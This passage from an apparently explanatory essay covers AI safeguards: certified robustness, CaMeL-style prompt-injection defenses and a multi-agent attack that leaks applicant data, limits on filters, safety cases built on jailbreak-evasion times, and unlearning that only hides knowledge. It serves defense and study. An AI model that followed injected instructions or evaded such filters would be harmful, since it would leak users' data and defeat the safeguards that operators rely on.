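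A smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel value. An ordinary classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts slightly and mostly overlaps the original one, so a label that led by a wide margin is still the most common.

Let σ be the amount of noise (its standard deviation), p_A the winning label's share of the votes and p_B the runner-up's share. No change smaller than R can alter the result, where

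R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 2.33 for 99% and −2.33 for 1%. If σ is 0.5 and the vote is 99% to 1%, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. The limit ε used earlier instead capped the change to any one value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change of size 1.0 could alter 100 pixel values by 25 each, or 1,000 by 8 each.

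To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes when the image shifts. That classifier divides images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. In the example, a change of size 1.0 could cut the winner's share from 99% to about 63%, which is still a majority, and a change of 1.16 could cut it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can extend the guarantee without knowing more about the classifier, because for any larger change some classifier with the same vote shares would fail.

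The theorem assumes nothing about the underlying network, so it applies to networks of any size. Masked gradients can't produce a false certificate, because the calculation involves no attack.

In practice, nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so researchers estimate them from a sample. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and another 10,000 to estimate its share. It then uses a lower limit on that share, which has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too high. If the limit is below a half, the classifier gives no answer. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the limit is only 99.93%, so with the study's noise level (σ = 0.25) no certificate can exceed about 0.80.

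Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. Cohen and colleagues measured it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Size of change covered | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Covering larger changes takes more noise, which makes the images harder to recognize. Newer results on the easier CIFAR-10 photographs look much better, but they sometimes cover only tiny changes. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) reports 79.78% certified accuracy for one network against changes of size 8/255, which is enough to change only one value by 8. The attacker in RobustBench's standard test may change all 3,072 values by 8, which is 55 times as large by this measure, so the 79.78% is not comparable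 with the leaderboard's 73.71%. Results also depend on how researchers measure a change. When they add up the changes to individual values instead, the best earlier method listed in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) certifies 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a total of 0.5 and 29.2% at 3.0.

A certificate of 1.16 would not cover the invisible attack on GoogLeNet described at the start, which moved about 150,000 values by roughly one step each, for an overall size of about 1.5. *Position* (2025) notes that these guarantees concern additive changes, meaning amounts added to the pixel values. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many of those values a lot, although a person sees the same object. Nobody has a distance measure that separates jailbreaks from ordinary requests, so there is no similar certificate for the claim that a chatbot won't help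 someone build a weapon.

### Fixing an agent's plan before it reads anything

Developers can also limit what a successful attack achieves. The best-known example for prompt injection is a design called CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks her email assistant to find Bob's address in her messages and send him the sales report.

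1. A "privileged" language model reads her request and a description of the available tools, but none of her messages. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address, fetches the report and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the messages to a second, "quarantined" model, which cannot use any tools. This model returns an address.
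3. The interpreter labels the address with its source and the report with the people allowed to read it. These labels stay attached to anything the program computes from those values.
4. Before sending the report, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the action. The policy here might be that a report can go only to people allowed to read it.

Suppose an outsider sends the user a message with a hidden instruction to forward her whole mailbox. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tools, and the program has no step that forwards the mailbox. If the message instead gives a false address for Bob, the fixed program doesn't help, because sending the report is one of its steps. The policy stops this attack because the false address doesn't belong to anyone allowed to read the report, but if the company never wrote that policy, the attacker gets the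 report.

CaMeL also makes an agent somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's user tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop when several agents worked together on industrial tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

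Much of this loss occurs because the privileged model must write the whole program before seeing any data. It would struggle with a request such as "do whatever my boss's last email asks", because the steps depend on the email.

### Related designs

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, a method that computer security researchers developed in the 1970s. It tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it, such as sending money to an account number found in a stranger's email. Developers can use it without setting the agent's plan in advance, but an injection can then influence which permitted actions the agent takes.

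CaMeL's policies check one action at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole job, such as "close every security ticket you open or pass it to a person". CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns the program into a map of its possible steps and checks every path before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes blocks a safe program.

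*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, all meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering any harmful action once an agent has read it.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
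| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | One model uses the tools and another reads outside text | Change the values that pass between them |
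| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps taken before the deletion |

Such a design may stop only part of an attack. If a separate model scores each CV, the job applicant who hid an instruction in his CV can't lower the other candidates' scores, but he can still raise his own. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees at all, and their designs are safer because they rule out some tasks.

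### When secure agents form an insecure system

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a guarantee for each agent may not hold for a group of them. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages. All three use CaMeL, and an attacker has planted an instruction in the database.

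The first two agents run their programs correctly, but the coordinator puts the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent. The third agent treats that request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the planted instruction before writing a program. That program sends the summary to Julie and also emails the applicants' data to the attacker.

The researchers proved that any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data has this weakness if agents can pass any result on in a request. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Multi-CaMeL lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

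In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.0% result adds little to the proof because the test used a fixed set of attacks, none of which worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defense. The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is more informative, because every attack that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent used the weakness the researchers had identified.

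Multi-CaMeL still allows an attack called branch steering. If a user tells an agent to pay an invoice once the supplier's records show a delivery, someone who can alter those records can trigger the payment without a delivery. The user loses money, but the guarantee isn't violated because the payment is a step in the program.

### Proofs about the surrounding software

CaMeL's guarantee rests on an argument about its design, and its interpreter's code could still contain mistakes. Formal verification addresses such mistakes. Someone writes an exact specification of what a program should do, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step of a proof that the code meets the specification.

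Formally verifying software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program random or damaged inputs and check for crashes. The proofs cover 239 of these test programs and every input under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years despite existing tests designed to find them.

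In November, Google DeepMind went beyond proofs about crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents proved that the code behind the messaging app Signal protects its users' conversations in several specific ways. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but a proof checker has verified them, so a skeptic needs to examine only the roughly 26,000 lines that state what the agents had to prove and how the processor behaves.

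Neither project proved anything about how a language model behaves. If the email assistant opens attachments with a verified library, a damaged attachment can't crash that library in the ways the proof covers. But the library will still pass a prompt injection in an attachment to the model. Proving that the model resists the injection would require an exact definition of resistance that covers every possible text, and nobody has written one.

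Even for ordinary software, a proof is only as good as its specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a study of AI-written proofs, separates three questions: whether the checker accepted the proof, whether the specification refers to anything meaningful, and whether it captures what people wanted. A checker will accept a proof that code meets a condition that is always true, but such a proof establishes nothing about the code. A proof that a library never crashes is useful, but the library can still return the wrong answer.

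A proof can also rest on false assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation examined a claim that developers had formally verified parts of SP1, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The developers had openly assumed that memory behaves consistently and that certain lookup tables are correct. The foundation went through the code to list every assumption and proved statement. Anyone who relies on a proof about a safeguard should have such a list.

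*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from it. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company does verification work, call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it does not show that the toolkit is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but takes little comfort from hearing that someone has verified a system, because people mean very different things by that.

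### Why no filter can catch everything

Theorists have also proved limits on what filters can do. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior is acceptable. A filter that must recognize all malicious code faces this problem. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that detecting malware is hard in practice too.

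The second result applies to texts of limited length. Suppose a user can have a model write its answers in any reversible code, and the filter receives the coded answer but not the code. Any harmless-looking text could then stand for a forbidden one, so the filter has to block everything or allow everything.

The assumptions matter because models make mistakes with complicated codes, although they make fewer when they have tools for running programs. A filter that reads the whole exchange, like Anthropic's newer one, can also detect when the user asks for a code and may block the request. But it can't always determine what complicated instructions will produce, so a cautious developer would have to block some legitimate requests as well.

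Glukhov and colleagues also describe attackers who collect harmless answers in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. The attacker has to know how the answers fit together, but a filter that judges each conversation separately can't stop this even in principle, because each answer is acceptable on its own. Glukhov and colleagues recommend restricting who gets access and monitoring what users do over time.

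*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that some models cannot have a reliable filter on their inputs. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open. The model can open a puzzle that contains a harmful request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't, so it can't distinguish that request from an innocent one. Blocking whatever looks suspicious doesn't help, because the filter would have to block the innocent requests too.

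This result assumes that such puzzles exist and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also concerns a model built specially for the proof, whose behavior Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. They answer that attackers have exploited flaws that once seemed equally artificial, including one used to steal over $60 million of the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. A second theorem covers output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognize from the answer, as with a complex business plan whose effects appear only later.

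Together, these results are a good reason to reject any claim that an outside filter catches every harmful exchange, even if no one has broken the filter yet. They don't show that any particular product is easy to attack. A filter could still stop nearly every attacker with two weeks and $5,000, and testers can check that kind of claim. The theorem about input filters also doesn't cover checks on a model's internal activations, such as the one Anthropic added to its classifiers.

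### What to attack when there is a proof

A proof should change how testers spend their time. With a design like CaMeL, they can replace the quarantined model with a program that returns whatever values they choose and see how much damage results, instead of searching for wording that fools the model. If they still can't get the planted code out of the mailbox, no email could do it through that route, however it was worded.

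Testers should then attack the assumptions behind the guarantee. Someone may have added a tool without writing a policy for it, or marked a source as trusted when outsiders can edit it. CaMeLoT, for example, treats the output of some tools as trusted, so testers should check who can write to them. They should also attack every point where one agent passes text to another. If the system asks users to approve risky actions, testers should include tired and busy users, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that such people approve unsafe ones.

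Testers should first attack a certified classifier within its certified limit. Every attack there should fail, apart from the small error rate that sampling allows, so if many succeed, the code or the calculation contains a mistake. Testers should then try larger changes and other kinds of change, such as rotation. For a verified library, they can put an old bug back into the code and rerun the proof. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't cover that bug.

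CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no protection when the user is the attacker. A company that sells the email assistant still has to test whether users can jailbreak it, just as it would for a product with no proof.

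## Building a safety case on a tested safeguard

Suppose a red team reports that getting past an assistant's safeguards takes about four weeks of work. The company still has to decide whether four weeks is enough protection to release the assistant. That depends on how many people would try to cause harm with it, how long they would keep trying, and how much harm they could cause without it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* calls this gap between test results and release decisions a key challenge. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, wrote their example safety case in May 2025 to show one way to close it.

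### Five steps from a rule to a decision

The example builds on the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published that February, which recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop the system from giving harmful answers, some keep dangerous people from using it at all, and some keep the others working over time.
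3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either running the tests or checking the developer's own.
4. Plan regular re-tests, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and preferably show the reasoning to outsiders who can criticize it.

The institute illustrates step 1 with the requirement that safeguards "must prevent" users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. No known safeguard could meet that requirement if it means preventing every attempt. Clymer and colleagues set a limit, T, on the harm that the assistant may add, measured for instance in expected deaths or financial damage per year. They assume an attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an attempt only if he spends more than two weeks on it. Their hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse, filters questions and answers,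 checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reported jailbreaks and repairs the safeguards daily.

### The claims and their evidence

The tree below shows the argument outlined earlier in more detail. Each claim depends on the ones indented below it, and the evidence Clymer and colleagues offer is in italics.

- The assistant does not raise the risk of a certain kind of harm above T.
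  - It could do so only by helping novices along one particular route. *(Experts' assessment of what the unguarded model can do)*
  - While the safeguards and the developer's procedures are in place, its help along that route leaves the risk below T.
    - If the tests err, they overstate the risk for the coming month.
      - The requests in the test represent what novices would ask for. *(Expert judgment)*
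      - The tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones in the product. *(A comparison of the two)*
      - The testers are at least as able, well equipped and motivated as the novices. *(Their credentials, pay and access)*
      - The model behaves in the test as it will in use. *(An argument that it has no plausible reason to do otherwise)*
      - The risk estimate is more likely too high than too low. *(Expert judgment)*
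    - The developer will correct a rising risk within a month of identifying it. *(Written procedures)*
    - The estimated risk for the coming month is below T. *(The estimate itself)*
  - The safeguards will stay in place and keep working. *(Written procedures, and a judgment that no outsider is likely to remove them)*

The red team provides direct evidence for only part of the safety case. A developer could hire excellent attackers and still have a weak case because the requests were unrepresentative or the estimate was too low. Written procedures are also weak evidence that a company will act in time. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers rehearse their response before release, and a record of a successful rehearsal would be better evidence than the procedure alone.

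### Turning testing time into a risk estimate

Each tester works through a set of harmful requests while the developer records how many the tester has fulfilled and how long it took. A grader scores each submitted answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model. The tester can start with the easiest requests and resubmit a weak answer after five minutes, without penalty. Both rules make the task easier than a real attacker's. The developer then adds the time the tester would have lost to bans, which a separate team measures.

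These times go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, a calculation of how much the assistant adds to the risk that existed without it. Let p(t) be the chance that someone who spends time t on an attempt succeeds. It has three versions: p_none without the assistant, p_pre with the unguarded assistant and p_post with the guarded one. The function f(t) describes how much time different people are willing to spend. There are a attempts a year, and each success does damage D on average. The risk without the assistant and the risk with the guarded assistant are

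R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

and the added risk, or uplift, is

U = R_post − R_none

Each risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success. The paper prints p_pre in the formula for R_none, which must be a slip, since the paper defines R_none as the risk with no assistant. The version above corrects it. The printed formula would subtract the unguarded model's risk, so almost any safeguard would make the assistant seem to reduce crime.

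One more equation connects the red team's results to the guarded model:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests fulfilled, Q is the number a novice makes per week with the unguarded model, and E(r) is the number of weeks it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Someone who spends r/Q weeks on the project and E(r) weeks on evasion has the same chance of success as someone who spends only r/Q weeks with the unguarded model. The safeguards therefore work by using up the attacker's time.

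### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 people who attempt some harm, half give up after 4 weeks and half after 12. Without the assistant, 0.1% of the first group and 0.5% of the second succeed. With an unguarded assistant, those rates rise to 1% and 5%, and someone who spent 8 weeks would have a 3% chance of succeeding. Getting past the safeguards takes 4 weeks.

The people with 12 weeks have 8 left after evading the safeguards, so 3% of them succeed. The people with 4 weeks have none left. The equation could give them no chance of success, but they can still work without the assistant, so their rate stays at 0.1%. The equation therefore needs a floor equal to the success rate without the assistant.

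| Situation | 4-week group | 12-week group | Successes per 100 attempts | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3 | |
| Unguarded assistant | 1% | 5% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Safeguards that take 4 weeks to evade | 0.1% | 3% | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Same safeguards, after someone publishes a jailbreak that works at once | 1% | 5% | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The safeguards cut the added successes by a little more than half. With ten attempts a year, the assistant would add about one success every eight years with the safeguards, compared with about one every four years without them. The lower rate might be tolerable for a costly fraud but not for an attack that kills thousands.

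A published jailbreak removes the safeguard's whole benefit because everyone can copy it. It could also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If the number of attempts doubled to 200, there would be 6 successes, up from 0.3, so the assistant would add 5.7. The uplift model does not account for this increase in attempts because it assumes a fixed number.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Several hours is a small part of the 12 weeks available to someone in the example, so the added successes would stay close to 2.7. Novices are slower than the institute's experts, and bans would delay them further, so the real delay could be longer. But a novice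 who downloads a finished jailbreak may need less time than the expert who found it.

Making the model itself less useful for harm can work as well as a strong barrier. If the assistant raised the success rates to only 0.5% and 2.5% without safeguards, it would add 1.2 successes, slightly fewer than the stronger assistant adds behind a four-week barrier. A published jailbreak would not change that figure. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases contain little about such training choices. Clymer and colleagues do mention removing dangerous material from the training data but call its effectiveness an open question, partly because the same knowledge often has legitimate uses.

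### Testing after release and the one-month limit

A released model faces far more attackers than any red team could supply, so the developer in the example keeps testing after release. Its red team can spend months on one idea, monitor social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards, and if that fails, it restricts access.

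To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure. Novices start their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a jailbreak appears that makes the safeguards useless. The risk climbs gradually, because people partway through an attempt still need time to finish. With the example settings, the risk took three months to exceed T.

The month for repairs starts only once the developer has identified the problem, which leaves about two months to notice it. That seems enough for a jailbreak posted on a public forum, but a small group that keeps its method private might go unnoticed for longer. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no extra attempts and that novices gain nothing from more than a fixed number of answers a day. If someone can instead collect every answer he needs while the jailbreak works and use them later, the repair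 comes too late to stop him.

The reasoning fails for harms that take only a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. An injected instruction can make the email assistant leak a message in seconds, so a repair next month protects other users but comes too late for that one. Openly downloadable models are harder still. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that a developer cannot effectively take such a model offline, because other people have copies.

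When serious harm could occur before a safeguard is repaired, the developer should not count on the repair. It would need to show that the risk stays below T while the safeguards are down, which in the worked example means accepting 2.7 added successes instead of 1.25. Failing that, it could release the model only to vetted users, or help the likely victims prepare. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, include both options in Google DeepMind's plans, and give using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly as an example of the second.

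### How the claims fare against the record

The claim that the requests are representative rests entirely on expert judgment, and it covers only one route to harm. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the study's other four domains. A safety case about biology would have been stronger for the newer model, even though the overall danger may not have fallen. The developer therefore needs good evidence for the claim, near the top of the tree, that no other route matters.

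Timm and colleagues also warn that people stopped by one model's safeguards may turn to another company's model. This creates a loophole in the uplift model, which counts only the risk that a new assistant adds. If a rival already offers the same help with weak safeguards, the existing risk in the worked example is 3.0, so a new assistant adds almost nothing even without safeguards. Every company could then excuse its own product by citing a rival's. A regulator could close the loophole by requiring developers to calculate the risk as if no comparable model were available.

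In at least one case, the tested safeguards clearly did not match the product's. Anthropic ran its longest human test on a prototype, which it then replaced with a lighter version. Clymer and colleagues allow small differences if they make the test easier for attackers. This rule is sensible, but someone has to check that the test still meets it each time the developer changes a filter.

Comparing individual testers with individual novices may miss the main danger, which is that a novice needs only one successful person's method. Only a handful of people beat Anthropic's public challenge, so the average participant was a poor guide to what the crowd could do. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that a company's failure to misuse its own model proves little if real attackers will try much harder. They propose compensating by giving testers extra advantages, such as loosened safeguards.

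Claude Fable 5 is a test of the claim about timely correction. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic withdrew the model as soon as the US government's order of June 12 took effect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced its return on July 1, 19 days later. In the meantime, the company trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

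A developer can evidently cut off access at once and produce a repair within a month. But Anthropic withdrew the model only when a disputed government order forced it to. A published limit on risk, with an estimate of how much the bypass raised that risk, would have given the two sides something specific to argue about. The repair, a new filter, also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

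The 99% is a static result because it covers only one known technique. Timm and colleagues expect companies to patch the exact wording of a public jailbreak, so they rewrite the underlying trick before testing it. The rewritten version may still work, as new rings of stones did against KataGo. The month allowed for correction should therefore include time for testers to adapt the old attack to the new filter.

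### When a claim should expire

Most products don't become less safe because somebody publishes an idea, but an AI safeguard can. The AI Security Institute accordingly recommends regular reassessment, and Goemans and colleagues would attach a revision protocol to the safety case, a document saying how to update it when circumstances change. It would be simpler still to give each claim an expiry date. The company with the email assistant could write that its claim about version 3.2 lapses on June 1, or earlier if one of these things happens:

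- The company changes the model or one of its filters, or gives the assistant a new tool.
- Someone publishes a new kind of attack that might work on it.
- The product spreads to users whose mailboxes are worth far more to an attacker.

Three months is arbitrary, but it suits an industry that replaces its models so often. When the claim lapses, the company should stop repeating it until testers have attacked the current version. It does not have to withdraw the product unless the safeguard was the only thing preventing severe harm.

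Re-testing can start with an inexpensive random search for jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues tested Grok and Gemini, jailbreaks assembled at random and jailbreaks chosen by an expert identified nearly the same weak spots, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and domain. A company could therefore assign its more expensive experts to the areas where the random search succeeds most. It should not skip expert testing just because the random search finds nothing.

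### Matching the evidence to the harm

Requiring a full safety case for a student's paper about a new filter would be unreasonable, but some products that protect a great deal have far too little evidence to support them. The scale below, which is a proposal rather than an existing standard, applies the earlier rule that the permitted chance of error shrinks as the harm grows. Each row also requires the evidence in the rows above it.

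| Use of the claim | What happens if it is false | Evidence to require | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research claim, such as "this detector resists attackers who know how it works" | Other researchers waste time or build on a mistake | A stated threat model, an adaptive attack by the authors that works without the defense, and code that others can attack | When someone publishes a stronger attack |
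| Product claim, such as the one about the email assistant | Some users lose money or privacy, and the company can limit the damage | Outside attackers with the full budget in the claim, a test of the version on sale, a checked grader, and the rate at which the product blocks ordinary requests | At every significant change, and at least every three months |
| Sole barrier to severe harm, such as a filter on a model that could help a novice kill many people | Many people could die before anyone corrects the failure | Several outside teams with different methods and a measured ability to find planted flaws, a risk estimate that stays below the limit on pessimistic guesses, and a rehearsed way to cut off access | Continuously |

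A research claim about a fixed set of known attacks needs only a static test, as long as the authors state that the claim is limited to those attacks. For a product, a static test is still a useful first check. Timm and colleagues propose that a model should at least resist a published set of jailbreak techniques and their combinations. They say that a model that fails could have been better protected with methods competitors already use, and that a model may still be insecure even if it passes.

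The standard in the last row is high because a few failed attacks don't make undetected flaws unlikely enough, as the calculations about unbroken defenses showed. Some developers won't be able to meet it, but they could vet users, limit the model's tools or remove the dangerous ability so that the safeguard is no longer the only barrier. An extra barrier counts only if it would still work when the safeguard fails.

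Even the evidence in the last row is not enough for an open release if a failure could cause harm before the developer can cut off access. Testing can show that such a failure is unlikely, but the developer would still be unable to respond in time if one occurred.

### Do safety cases make people overconfident?

The engineer Nancy Leveson is probably the best-known critic of safety cases, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). One of her main objections is confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest.

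The standard cautionary example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its safety case was "riddled with errors" and missed the key dangers. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report blamed the use of safety cases for a "culture of paper safety", in which documents replaced real precautions.

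Leveson prefers rules that tell a company which procedures to follow. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids the bias because the company doesn't choose what to show the regulator. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson called that a bold statement in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, so a comparison between industries is weak evidence of what safety cases do.

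Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, but accept the objection about confirmation bias as credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without this bias. Builders of adversarial defenses have shown the same tendency without writing safety cases, so abolishing safety cases would not eliminate it.

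A fixed list of required tests is weak against attackers because both they and developers can learn what is on it. Leveson's idea works better for reporting tests than for deciding which attacks to try. A regulator could require developers to disclose every test they ran, including the ones that went badly, while leaving testers free to try any attack.

Someone should also be assigned to argue against the safety case. Goemans and colleagues include in theirs a set of "defeaters", which are explicit statements of how a claim could fail despite the evidence. Other AI researchers have suggested that reviewers read the safety case alongside a separate risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. A working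 attack has an advantage over either document, because a biased author can't easily explain away a harmful answer that anyone can reproduce.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

Nobody knows how many people would attempt a rare crime with an AI model or how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think it is generally better than having none. Shah and colleagues say that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that connecting this to overall risk needs more research. Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit because they think it would suggest a precision that nobody can yet achieve.

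The worked example shows how much the result can depend on a guess about people's patience, which red-teaming cannot test. With the four-week barrier, the assistant adds 0.025 successes for each person willing to spend 12 weeks. That comes to about 0.6 if a quarter of the 100 people are that patient and about 1.9 if three-quarters are. If the limit were 1.5, the assistant would pass with fewer than 60 such people and fail with more.

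Some conclusions hold regardless of how long people keep trying. If evading the safeguards takes only a few hours, the assistant adds from 0.9 successes, if everyone gives up after 4 weeks, to 4.5, if everyone gives up after 12. Even the lower figure exceeds a limit of 0.5, so a developer with that limit can reject the release. Clymer and colleagues likewise say that a developer may not need an uplift model when the red team's results are clear, for instance when novices would spend more time finding a jailbreak than the assistant would save them.

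A developer should therefore publish the range of results that reasonable guesses produce, and say which guess would reverse its decision. It can reasonably act on the middle of the range if the product's failures are small and reversible, but it should act on the pessimistic end if the safeguard is the only barrier to severe harm. Clymer and colleagues warn that combining many cautious assumptions can produce false alarms and burden companies for no benefit, so critics should have to defend their pessimistic numbers too. In the example, a critic who says that 75 of the 100 would persist for 12 weeks needs a reason, such as records of how long people spent planning similar crimes.

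## Testing claims about alignment in the same way

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumes that the danger comes from users and that the model behaves the same in testing as it will in use. Developers who let models work unsupervised also need evidence for the second assumption. A model is aligned, roughly, if it pursues the goals its developer intended even when nobody is trying to trick it. Typical alignment claims are that a model has no hidden goal, that it is honest, or that it behaves the same when nobody is watching.

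Claims such as "honest" and "no hidden goal" are as vague as "robust to prompt injection", but some of them can be made precise. Suppose the company with the email assistant says the assistant is honest. The company could make this testable by claiming that when the assistant reports having sent, filed or deleted something, the mail server's records agree at least 999 times in 1,000, even if the user has said nobody will check. The company still has the burden of proof, and it still needs a test that would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. "No hidden goal" is harder to test, because there are no comparable records of what a model is trying to achieve.

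### Knowledge that was supposed to be gone

Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget a dangerous subject, such as how to attack computer systems, while keeping the rest of its knowledge. Developers usually test it by asking the model questions about the subject. A low score could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model still has it but has learned not to use it. The difference matters most for models that people can download, because users could retrain them to use any knowledge that remains.

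In 2024 Łucki and colleagues, and separately Deeb and Roger, used a little further training to recover much of the knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took publicly released models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity and compared their individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, with the same neurons in the original model. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The unlearning that generalized seemed to work like a backdoor, a learned switch that changes a model's behavior for a certain kind of input.

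Gradient masking misled testers of image classifiers in a similar way. A developer who claims that a model no longer has certain knowledge should therefore let testers retrain the model. If the developer claims only that the model won't answer questions on the subject, ordinary jailbreak testing is enough.

### Training that improves only the test score

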